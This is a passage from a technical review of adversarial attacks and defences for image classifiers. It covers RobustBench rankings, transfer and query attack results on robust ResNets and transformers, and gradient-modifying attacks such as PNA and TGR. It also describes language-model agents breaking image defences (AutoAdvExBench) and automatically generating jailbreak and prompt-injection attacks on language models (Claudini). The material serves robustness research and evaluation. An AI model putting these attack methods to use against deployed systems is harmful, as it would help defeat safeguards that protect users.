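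The model list in the RobustBench software package has entries up to 2024. A Swin-L, a large transformer that computes attention within local windows, ranks first with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy after training with a method called MIMIR. Another Swin-L follows with 59.56% robust accuracy. The best convolutional network, a ConvNeXt-L, has 58.48%, the robust ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96%, and a standard ResNet-50 has 0.00%. AutoAttack found an adversarial example within 4/255 for every picture that the standard network had classified correctly.

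Five of the ten highest entries are transformers, but the training seems to matter more than the architecture. A Swin-B from 2022 has 38.30% robust accuracy, while one from 2023 has 56.16%. A robust ViT-B from the same study as the 2022 Swin-B has 34.40%, slightly less than the ResNet-50, a much older design. The transformers in most attack tables had no adversarial training, so the success rates of attacks against them are little evidence of how robust the transformers in this ranking are.

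Robust accuracy covers only pictures inside the box of allowed perturbations. Croce and colleagues also tested three robust CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for a standard network. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but the fog result is further evidence against a single scale of difficulty on which robust models are always harder targets.

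### Thirteen attacks on two ResNet-50 networks

Djilani and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with the robust one from 2020. They ran 13 untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures that RobustBench uses. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's answer.

Nine of the attacks were transfer attacks, computed on a surrogate network, a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training. They included MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM, the last of which blurs the gradient. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM correct each gradient with gradients from neighbouring pictures, and ADMIX blends in parts of other pictures. GHOST randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, LGV collects several versions of the surrogate during extra training, and UAP computes one perturbation intended to work on most pictures.

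The other four attacks sent queries to the victim model:

- Square changes randomly placed squares of the picture and relies on the victim's scores to guide the search.
- SignFlip sees only the victim's labels and reverses the direction of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation.
- BASES attacks a weighted combination of ten standard surrogates and adjusts the weights according to the victim's answers.
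- TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on four standard surrogates, then uses queries to search among the perturbations that the generator can produce.

The table gives the success rates in percent for the eleven attacks that the paper covers at all three budgets.

| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77 | 1.53 | 3.53 | 10.52 |
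| DI-FGSM | 71.31 | 1.94 | 4.18 | 12.11 |
| TI-FGSM | 43.59 | 2.30 | 4.68 | 15.61 |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 12.74 |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00 | 1.85 | 4.09 | 13.21 |
| ADMIX | 77.90 | 2.54 | 4.68 | 14.24 |
| UAP | 8.89 | 0.98 | 2.37 | 9.93 |
| GHOST | 64.53 | 1.68 | 3.59 | 11.27 |
| LGV | 90.11 | 1.33 | 5.25 | 15.16 |
| BASES | 81.08 | 2.83 | 5.09 | 13.76 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 3.56 | 9.52 | 32.67 |

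At 4/255, LGV, BASES and TREMBA succeeded against the standard network on 81% to 90% of the pictures. All 13 attacks had success rates below 17% against the robust network. Square did best with 16.05%, and SignFlip reached 4.29%.

Some figures differ between the paper's tables. LGV scores 1.33% on the robust ResNet-50 in one table and 2.92% in another, and ADMIX scores 77.90% or 99.95% on the standard network, depending on the table. Neither difference changes the overall result. The drop that the paper highlights for LGV, from 87.39% to 2.17%, compares a standard ResNet-50 with a robust ResNet-18, so the networks differ in architecture as well as training. Comparing two ResNet-50 networks avoids this problem, and the drop is about as large.

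The paper also gives a figure of 79% for Square in two different contexts. In its summary of the experiment, Square falls from 79.04% to 16.06%, which suggests that 79.04% is the rate on the standard network at 4/255. Elsewhere, Square reaches 79% after Djilani and colleagues raise the budget to 16/255 and double the number of queries. That passage is about the narrowing gap between the two networks, so it could mean that Square nearly defeats the robust network at the larger budget. But the paper also states that TREMBA is the only attack to rise above 30% at very large budgets. The paper's tables don't show which reading is correct, so only the 16% figure is safe to quote.

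### Larger budgets, more steps and more queries

Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the attacks' success rates on the robust network five- to twelvefold. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the network's robustness does not collapse. This is fair for the transfer attacks, whose success rates reached at most 15.61%, but TREMBA succeeded on almost a third of the images.

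The larger budget also allows a rough comparison with the 2017 networks. In 2019, the translation-invariant attack combined with DIM had an average success rate of 53.7% on the three ensemble-trained networks, using one standard ResNet as the surrogate. TI-FGSM, which the *RobustBlack* experiments also ran with random resizing, reached 15.61% on the robust ResNet-50 from a similar surrogate. The two tests used different images and counted successes differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that multi-step training protects much better than ensemble training against this kind of attack.

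At the same budget, LGV reaches 44.6% on the adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, still about three times the 15.16% it reaches here. Errors on clean pictures may explain much of the difference, since the robust ResNet-50 misclassifies 36% of them.

More steps made little difference to the transfer attacks. At 16/255, going from ten steps to fifty raised MI-FGSM from 10.52% to 12.67% and TI-FGSM from 15.61% to 18.69%, and no attack gained more than about three points. The extra steps follow the surrogate's gradients, so they add no information about the victim.

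The effect of more queries is less clear. Doubling the number raised BASES only from 13.76% to 14.05%, but raised TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%. Djilani and colleagues call both effects negligible, which seems too strong for TREMBA's gain of five points. At 4/255, four times the usual computation raised TREMBA from 3.56% to 5.24% and left BASES slightly lower, at 2.56%.

TREMBA's standard setting allows about 4,000 queries per image, yet at 4/255 it did much worse than Square, which had at most 1,000. This is probably because TREMBA searches only among perturbations that its generator learned from standard networks. Square uses no surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and target can't affect it.

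### A success rate is a lower bound

Consider the pictures that a network classifies correctly, and let v be the share of them for which at least one picture in the box fools the network. An attack that succeeds on a picture proves that the picture belongs to this group. An attack that fails proves nothing, because it has tried only a few of the pictures in the box. So for every attack A:

success rate of A ≤ v

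Each attack therefore gives a lower bound on the network's vulnerability v, and the highest bound is the most informative. For the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, the lower bound is 2.92% from LGV (the higher of its two figures), 16.05% from Square, and 43.84% from AutoAttack. Someone who ran only the transfer attacks might think the network was safe on 97% of the pictures, although adversarial examples exist for at least 43.84% of them.

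The RobustBench figures for the same network roughly match the 43.84% that Djilani and colleagues report. The network's clean accuracy is 64.02% and its robust accuracy is 34.96%, so AutoAttack succeeds on about 45% of the pictures the network classified correctly. The true v may be higher, since AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples.

The bounds also help explain why transfer attacks do so badly on this network. On the standard ResNet-50, nearly every picture has an adversarial example within 4/255, and LGV succeeds on 90% of the pictures. On the robust network, at least 44% of the pictures have one, but LGV succeeds on only about 3%. Adversarial training cut the share of vulnerable pictures by a factor of at most 2.3, while LGV's success rate fell by a factor of about 31. The success rate therefore fell mostly because an attack on a standard surrogate fails to find adversarial examples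 that still exist.

A transfer attack also gives only a lower bound on the best success rate that attackers without access to the network could achieve. That rate may well be lower than v, and a defender might reasonably argue that adversarial examples are harmless if such attackers can't find them. But several of the same attacks succeed roughly ten times as often against a robust ResNet-18 when the attacker replaces the standard surrogate with a robust one, and Square reaches more than a third of AutoAttack's success rate without using gradients.

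Transfer results are easier to interpret next to a white-box result. A transfer success rate of 30% would be poor on a standard network but impressive on the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255, where it would be about two thirds of what AutoAttack achieves. At 8/255 and 16/255, the tables in *RobustBlack* cover only black-box attacks, so they do not show how many adversarial examples the transfer attacks missed.

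### Nine robust models

In their second experiment, Djilani and colleagues repeated the test on nine robust models from RobustBench. They added a further transfer attack, SGM, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections. The models fall into four groups:

- Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-50-2 with plain adversarial training.
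- Singh and colleagues trained a small ViT with a few convolutional layers, called a ConvStem, in front. Djilani and colleagues treat these layers as the defence, although the model also had adversarial training.
- Liu and colleagues trained two ConvNeXt and two Swin models with adversarial training, extensive pre-training, heavy data augmentation and averaging of the network's weights.
- Bai and colleagues combined a robust Swin-L and a standard ConvNeXt V2 into one classifier.

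The table shows success rates in percent at 4/255, with the models in order of their vulnerability to AutoAttack.

| Victim model | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 4.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 3.56 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 3.22 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
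| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| ConvNeXt V2 + Swin-L | 25.48 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 | 2.94 |

None of the ten transfer attacks exceeded 1.14% on the four models of Liu and colleagues. Square again did best, reaching 8.56% to 8.90%, compared with 20.58% on the ResNet-18.

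Success rates this low make these models poor tests for comparing transfer attacks. With 5,000 pictures, a success rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM succeed 0.56% and 0.85% of the time on the Swin-L, a difference of about 15 pictures. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on a handful of pictures, as it does on easy victims, where nearly every strong attack succeeds almost all the time.

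Djilani and colleagues name large-scale data augmentation as the best defence against black-box attacks. Their experiment does not isolate its effect, because the models of Liu and colleagues also differ from the others in size, pre-training and architecture. Size alone does not seem to be the explanation, since moving from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L lowered AutoAttack's success rate by two points and had no consistent effect on the black-box attacks.

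### Whether white-box robustness predicts black-box robustness

Djilani and colleagues conclude that defences which resist AutoAttack also tend to resist black-box attacks. Some connection is to be expected, because the share of vulnerable pictures, v, caps the success rate of every attack, so lowering v also limits transfer attacks. But v does not determine how far below that cap a transfer attack's success rate will be. Two models with the same v can differ greatly in how easily an attacker finds their adversarial examples using a particular surrogate.

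The data are consistent with this. Across the eight models other than the mixed one, the rank correlation between AutoAttack's success rates and MI-FGSM's is 0.86, where 1 means the same order. Most of this agreement comes from the large differences between groups. Among the three plainly trained networks, AutoAttack succeeds most often on the ResNet-18, but all ten transfer attacks succeed more often on the ResNet-50. This may be because the surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2, resembles a ResNet-50 more closely than a ResNet-18.

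The mixed model is a clearer exception. AutoAttack has its lowest success rate on this model, and RobustBench ranks it close to the top with 58.50% robust accuracy. But BASES fools it on 4.77% of the pictures, a higher rate than on any of the other eight models and almost four times the rate on the Swin-L. MI-FGSM also has its highest success rate on this model. Including the mixed model lowers the rank correlation for MI-FGSM from 0.86 to 0.30.

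The likely explanation, which Djilani and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that half of the mixture is a standard network. Perturbations from a standard surrogate often fool another standard network, which can then shift the combined output towards a wrong label. This agrees with the results of Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), who ran 59 black-box attacks in 14,950 evaluations for *BlackboxBench* and found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy.

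The exception depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, the mixed model is weaker than the robust ResNet-50 against MI-FGSM (2.03% versus 1.68%). At 16/255, the order reverses (6.23% versus 11.24%), and the same happens with BASES. The mixed model remains weaker than the models of Liu and colleagues against both attacks. It is therefore less robust to these black-box attacks than its AutoAttack result suggests, but not always worse than plain adversarial training.

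A good AutoAttack score is thus useful evidence that a single adversarially trained network resists transfer attacks. It is weaker evidence for a system with an undefended component. The score can also be too high, because some defences cause AutoAttack to miss adversarial examples that a different attack would find.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

A gradient attack needs a gradient that points towards adversarial examples. A defence can make this gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, for instance by rounding values or adding random noise. A ready-made attack then fails, but its failure doesn't show whether the network is robust. An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence. The attacker may replace a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, average over the noise, or choose a loss for fooling both the network and a detector.

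Even AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, has broken several published defences. An early copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, their robust accuracy was 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

AutoAttack can also be too weak. MeanSparse, an operation added to a robust network after training, suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. According to RobustBench, it appeared to raise the best network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators then ran the PGD attacks with an approximation in place of the operation's gradient, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse.

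Croce and colleagues try to avoid most such cases by accepting only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop when they classify a picture. They argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, apart from some that come with a mathematical guarantee. The rule against randomness excludes DiffPure and randomised smoothing, two of the defences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

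The same problem affects the results that attack papers report against defences. If a transfer attack scores low against a defence that cleans the image, the defence may be robust, or the attack may not have been designed to get past the cleaning step. A new attack that scores higher may exploit only part of a weakness that an adaptive attacker could exploit much more fully.

### The labour of adaptive evaluation and its automation

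RobustBench's early documentation describes adaptive evaluation as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, since each defence needs its own attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that the most effective way to attack most image defences was for a person to write code for each one. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of small perturbations, and that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held it back. It predicts that evaluation will be even harder for large language models, where researchers do not agree on a precise definition of a successful attack.

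In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could take over this work for image defences. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. To build their benchmark, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of effort. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

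The agent received the code of each defence and 1,000 pictures, and had to return altered pictures within a fixed budget, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It worked in four stages:

1. It wrote a program that ran the defence on a picture and returned the scores for each label.
2. It made this program differentiable, so that it could compute gradients.
3. It ran FGSM to check that the gradients pointed in a useful direction.
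4. It extended FGSM to a multi-step attack.

A defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many early failures came from awkward or outdated code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Later failures came from the defences themselves. Some had operations without a useful gradient, and others had gradients that led away from adversarial examples, which the agent failed to correct.

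An unbroken defence in this benchmark may thus be robust, or its code may be difficult to run. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not prove a defence is weak, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of the defence.

Results improved quickly. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Several newer versions of these language models have since been released, so current agents would probably score higher.

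*Claudini* (2026) gave language-model agents a library of existing attacks and let them propose, test and improve new ones without human help. The resulting white-box attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods in jailbreaking and prompt injection tests on language models. The paper argues that such automated search should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Its results do not cover image classifiers, but attacking those is in some ways simpler, because the perturbation budget is exact and a program can check every success.

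## Vision transformers as test cases

The vision transformers in tables of attack results are usually standard models, without adversarial training. Transfer attacks often fail on them, but an attacker who can compute their gradients can fool them on almost every image. A low transfer success rate on a standard transformer therefore means that the attack missed adversarial examples that are easy to find with the model's gradients.

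### Standard and adversarially trained transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran white-box attacks on transformers and convolutional networks with standard training. Their ImageNet test used a perturbation budget of 0.062, almost 16/255, and images that the networks classified correctly. PGD, MI-FGSM and two other multi-step attacks reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to 0.0%. FGSM, a single-step attack, left ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized transformer with patches of 16×16 pixels) with 23.1% accuracy, ResNet-50 with 11.8% and a very large convolutional network with 60.9%. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore a poor guide to robustness.

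The benchmark of Wang and colleagues gives similar results. It tests ten attacks designed for transformers, with a ViT as the surrogate model. Eight fool that same ViT on 99.3% to 100% of the pictures. The other two reach 95.3% and 66.3%, and the attack with the lower rate uses its own specially trained surrogate. MI-FGSM computed on ResNet-50 fools the ViT on only 14.5% of the pictures, which is a very loose lower bound on the share that are vulnerable.

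Adversarial training makes vision transformers much more robust. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) found that AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 reduces the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer with standard training, to 0.0%. The best adversarially trained Swin-L in RobustBench keeps almost 60% at the same budget. Both models are transformers, so a column heading such as "Swin" means little unless the paper also states how the model was trained.

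### The dispute over transformer robustness

Researchers disagreed in 2021 about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues describe two papers with results in favour of transformers. Shao and co-authors reported that convolutions might make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Bhojanapalli and co-authors found that transformers with enough pre-training handled corrupted and unusual pictures better.

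Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons changed several things at once. A typical comparison set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, with about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, training length and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Bai's team instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs and got almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

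With a budget of 0.001, AutoAttack left DeiT-S with 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 17.8%. The transformer did better, but this budget is only about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 4/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero.

The researchers then trained both networks adversarially. DeiT-S again seemed more robust, keeping 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while ResNet-50 kept 26.41%. But the two networks also used different activation functions, which are the functions a network applies to its internal values. ResNet-50 used ReLU, which has a sharp bend at zero, and DeiT-S used GELU, which is smooth. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%, almost exactly the same accuracy as DeiT-S.

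The training recipe mattered about as much as the activation function:

- Adversarial training of DeiT-S with its usual strong augmentation failed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.
- Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe was stable but cost 8.4 points of accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. This is slightly more than the original gap between the two architectures under that attack.

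An attack that pasted up to four visible, textured patches into each picture had a similar outcome. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which augments training data by pasting part of one picture into another, while ResNet-50 had not. Training with CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%.

Transformers kept an advantage on pictures that no attacker had altered. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also found that DeiT-S generalised better than ResNet-50 when both used the same 300-epoch recipe, and attributed this to the architecture. The early claim is therefore right about unusual pictures but not about small adversarial perturbations. Bai and his co-authors tested only one pair of fairly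 small networks. However, the best ConvNeXt is about one point behind the best Swin in the RobustBench ranking, which suggests that the result also holds for larger networks.

### Why perturbations from a convolutional network transfer poorly

A transferred perturbation works only if it raises the victim's loss. Let L_v be the loss of the victim model and L_s the loss of the surrogate. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss changes by approximately:

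L_v(x + δ) − L_v(x) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L_v/∂xᵢ

FGSM on the surrogate sets δᵢ = ε · sign(∂L_s/∂xᵢ). Each colour value adds ε · |∂L_v/∂xᵢ| to the sum if the two gradients have the same sign, and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. In a white-box attack, all the signs agree. If the signs agree only about half the time, the contributions mostly cancel and the perturbation has little effect. The same reasoning applies to each step of an iterated attack.

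Three features of a transformer make its gradient differ from that of a convolutional network.

The first is the division into patches. A transformer turns the colour values of patch i, written xᵢ, into a token:

zᵢ = E · xᵢ + pᵢ

Here E is a learned matrix that is the same for every patch, and pᵢ encodes the position. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token, the gradient with respect to the pixels is Eᵀ · gᵢ, a mixture of patterns that each fill a whole patch and stop at its edge. In a convolutional network, the pixel gradient comes from small, overlapping filters that are not tied to the patch grid, so there is little reason to expect the signs of the two gradients to match.

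The second is attention. Let Z be the table of tokens, with one row for each token, and let W_Q, W_K and W_V be learned matrices. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, write one attention unit as:

A = softmax( Z·W_Q · (Z·W_K)ᵀ / √D ), Z′ = A · Z · W_V

D is the number of values that the unit uses for each token, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A small change dZ in the tokens changes the output in two ways:

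dZ′ = A · dZ · W_V + dA · Z · W_V

The first term changes the content that the tokens pass on, while the second changes the attention weights, which determine how strongly patches influence each other. An ordinary convolutional network has no direct counterpart to the second term because its filters stay fixed after training. A perturbation computed on such a network can still shift the transformer's attention, but it isn't optimized to do so.

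The third is how a perturbation's effect builds up with depth. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal values of a 12-layer ViT on clean and attacked pictures. The values were very similar in the first three layers, drifted apart in the middle layers and differed sharply in the last three. The attack was white-box, so it could tailor the perturbation to this build-up. A perturbation made on another network would probably build up less, although the experiment did not test transfer.

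Mahmood and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between these kinds of networks. For each pair, they used 1,000 pictures that both networks classified correctly, tried FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and kept the highest success rate. The table shows their ImageNet results in percent, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. BiT-50 and BiT-152 are ResNet-type convolutional networks that were trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of pictures, before training on ImageNet.

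| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

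Attacks from one ResNet fool the other 87% to 89% of the time, and attacks transfer between the two ViTs at similar rates. Attacks from ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16 only 23.8% of the time, compared with 44.0% in the reverse direction. One sentence in the paper swaps the rows and columns, which would swap these two rates, but the caption and worked examples support the reading given here.

Differences in gradients cannot fully explain the asymmetry, because *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found it with RayS and Square, two query attacks that use no gradients. Examples made on ViTs fooled convolutional networks much more often than the reverse. The paper tentatively suggests that these perturbations mostly disturb local detail, to which ViTs are less sensitive.

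Attacks in the table also transfer poorly between some convolutional networks, so architecture is not the only obstacle. ResNet-50 attacks fool BiT-152, another convolutional network, on 24.4% of the pictures, about the same as for ViT-B/16. Attacks from BiT-50 fool ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, although both are 50-layer residual networks. Pre-training and size probably account for much of this, though the experiment does not separate them. The ViTs were also pre-trained on a large collection, but attacks from BiT-50 fool them less than 10% of the time, so sharing pre-training data does not guarantee good transfer.

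### Attacks built for transformers

Attackers can use a transformer as the surrogate, but a plain gradient attack then overfits to that transformer. Several methods try to remove the parts of the gradient specific to one model.

Wei and colleagues proposed Pay No Attention (PNA), which drops the second term of the attention formula above. The surrogate still computes its attention weights normally, but the attack treats them as constants when it computes the gradient:

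dZ′ ≈ A · dZ · W_V

Dropping the attention gradients forces the perturbation to work by changing the content of the tokens, which other networks are more likely to share. To test this, Wei and his co-authors divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups and tried all eight combinations of keeping or dropping each group's gradients. The attack succeeded most often on other models when all the attention gradients were dropped and least often when all of them were kept.

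Their second method, PatchOut, changes which part of the perturbation the surrogate sees. At each step, the attack picks 130 of the 196 patches at random and applies the perturbation only to those. With M as a mask that is 1 on the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, the attack maximises:

L(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y) + λ · ‖δ‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value. Because the set of patches keeps changing, the perturbation cannot depend on one exact combination of them. The last term rewards a perturbation that is large overall, but the change to each colour value must stay within the budget.

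Wei and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates in percent. The last column covers the three ensemble-trained Inception networks from 2017.

| Parts used | Other transformers | Standard convolutional networks | Ensemble-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
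| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| Size term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PNA helps most, but the size term helps more than PatchOut. The size term makes the attack use more of the permitted change, which may also be part of why momentum works. Because this has nothing to do with transformers, some of the improvement from this "transformer-specific" attack is general. The paper's introduction gives 29.92% instead of 26.97% for the attack without any of the parts, which would make PNA's gain about three points smaller.

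Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, suspected that a few tokens with extreme gradients pull the perturbation towards features of one particular model. Their method, TGR, changes the gradient on its way back through each layer:

1. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed factor to reduce its overall variation.
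2. In each channel, it finds the k tokens with the largest gradients and the k tokens with the smallest.
3. It sets the gradients of those tokens to zero. In the attention weights, which link pairs of tokens, it clears the whole row and column of each extreme entry.
4. It passes the remaining gradient on to the layer before.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.8% over the best earlier attack on transformers and 6.2% on convolutional networks.

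Wei and colleagues describe another approach, the self-ensemble attack, which Naseer and co-authors proposed in 2021. A standard ViT produces its label at the last layer from a summary token called the class token. The attack reads a label from this token at every layer, and so treats one transformer as a set of classifiers that the perturbation must fool together. Some transformers have few class tokens or none, which limits the method. In Wei's tests, averaged over four surrogates, it did worse than MI-FGSM on all eight transformers. Li and colleagues, however, combined it with a stronger optimiser in their benchmark. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it fooled the nine other models 81.4% of the time on average, the best result among attacks that change how a surrogate's gradient is computed, but with ViT-B it did slightly worse than the optimiser alone.

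The experiments of Guesmi and Shafique show how these attacks have developed. The averages below, in percent, use ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and exclude its own white-box results. ATT, a 2024 attack, adjusts the gradient layer by layer and drops patches.

| Attack | Seven other transformers | Four standard convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.9 | 29.0 |
| PNA | 62.8 | 38.8 |
| TGR | 69.8 | 42.7 |
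| ATT | 77.4 | 49.8 |
| *TESSER* | 80.8 | 58.8 |

*TESSER*'s table gives its average on transformers as 83.2%, but that figure includes the 100% success rate on the surrogate itself, which the averages for the other attacks exclude. The same mistake affects the averages for all four surrogates. With this corrected, *TESSER*'s overall average on transformers falls from 86.88% to 85.0%, and its lead over ATT is about 4.6 points, compared with the 7.2 reported in the abstract.

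Success rates also vary widely among the transformers in the average. Adversarial examples that *TESSER* crafts on ViT-B/16 fool CaiT, DeiT and ConViT more than 90% of the time, but PiT only 61.7% and Visformer 68.3%. PiT shrinks its grid of tokens by pooling, and much of Visformer's design comes from convolutional networks. *TESSER*'s success rate on Inception v3, a purely convolutional network, is 63.4%, slightly higher than on PiT.

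### Transformers as surrogate models

Li and colleagues tested ten models as both surrogates and victims at a budget of 8/255. They conclude that transformers generally make better surrogates than older convolutional networks for "gradient computation" attacks, which change the loss or how the gradient passes back through the network. These attacks include PNA, the self-ensemble attack and SGM.

The table compares SGM attacks from two surrogates, both run with the stronger optimiser. All the victim models had classified the original images correctly, so each success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack reported in the paper.

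| Victim model | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 70.0 |
| VGG-19 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Inception v3 | 92.1 | 63.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| ViT-B | 51.7 | – |
| DeiT-B | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| BEiT-B | 63.2 | 84.4 |
| Swin-B | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 61.3 | 74.1 |

ViT-B averages 71.2%, only about three points better than ResNet-50's 68.0%. Its main advantage is consistency, since adversarial examples from ViT-B fool every victim at least 62.8% of the time, while the rate from ResNet-50 drops to 51.7%. ViT-B is therefore a reasonable choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, but ResNet-50 is better if the attacker expects an older convolutional network.

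The advantage also depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates and Swin-B was the second worst. Attacks made on convolutional networks can also transfer well. ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, averaged 81.2% with the LinBP attack, almost the same as DeiT-B with the self-ensemble attack.

Training again matters alongside architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. SGM attacks from ViT-B fool BEiT-B 84.4% of the time but DeiT-B only 71.2%, which is less often than they fool Swin-B and about as often as they fool VGG-19. When the attacks come from ResNet-50, success rates on the two newest convolutional networks, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B, are closer to the rate on BEiT-B than to the rate on VGG-19. So when an attack succeeds on VGG-19 but fails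 on a transformer, the reason may partly be that the transformer was trained with newer methods.

### What the transformer columns measure

Wang and colleagues report results for four transformers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows their results for a selection of attacks, in percent, and its last column is for the adversarially trained network in the same benchmark. I-FGSM reaches only 7.5% on the ViT, which suggests that errors on clean images explain little of these figures.

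| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
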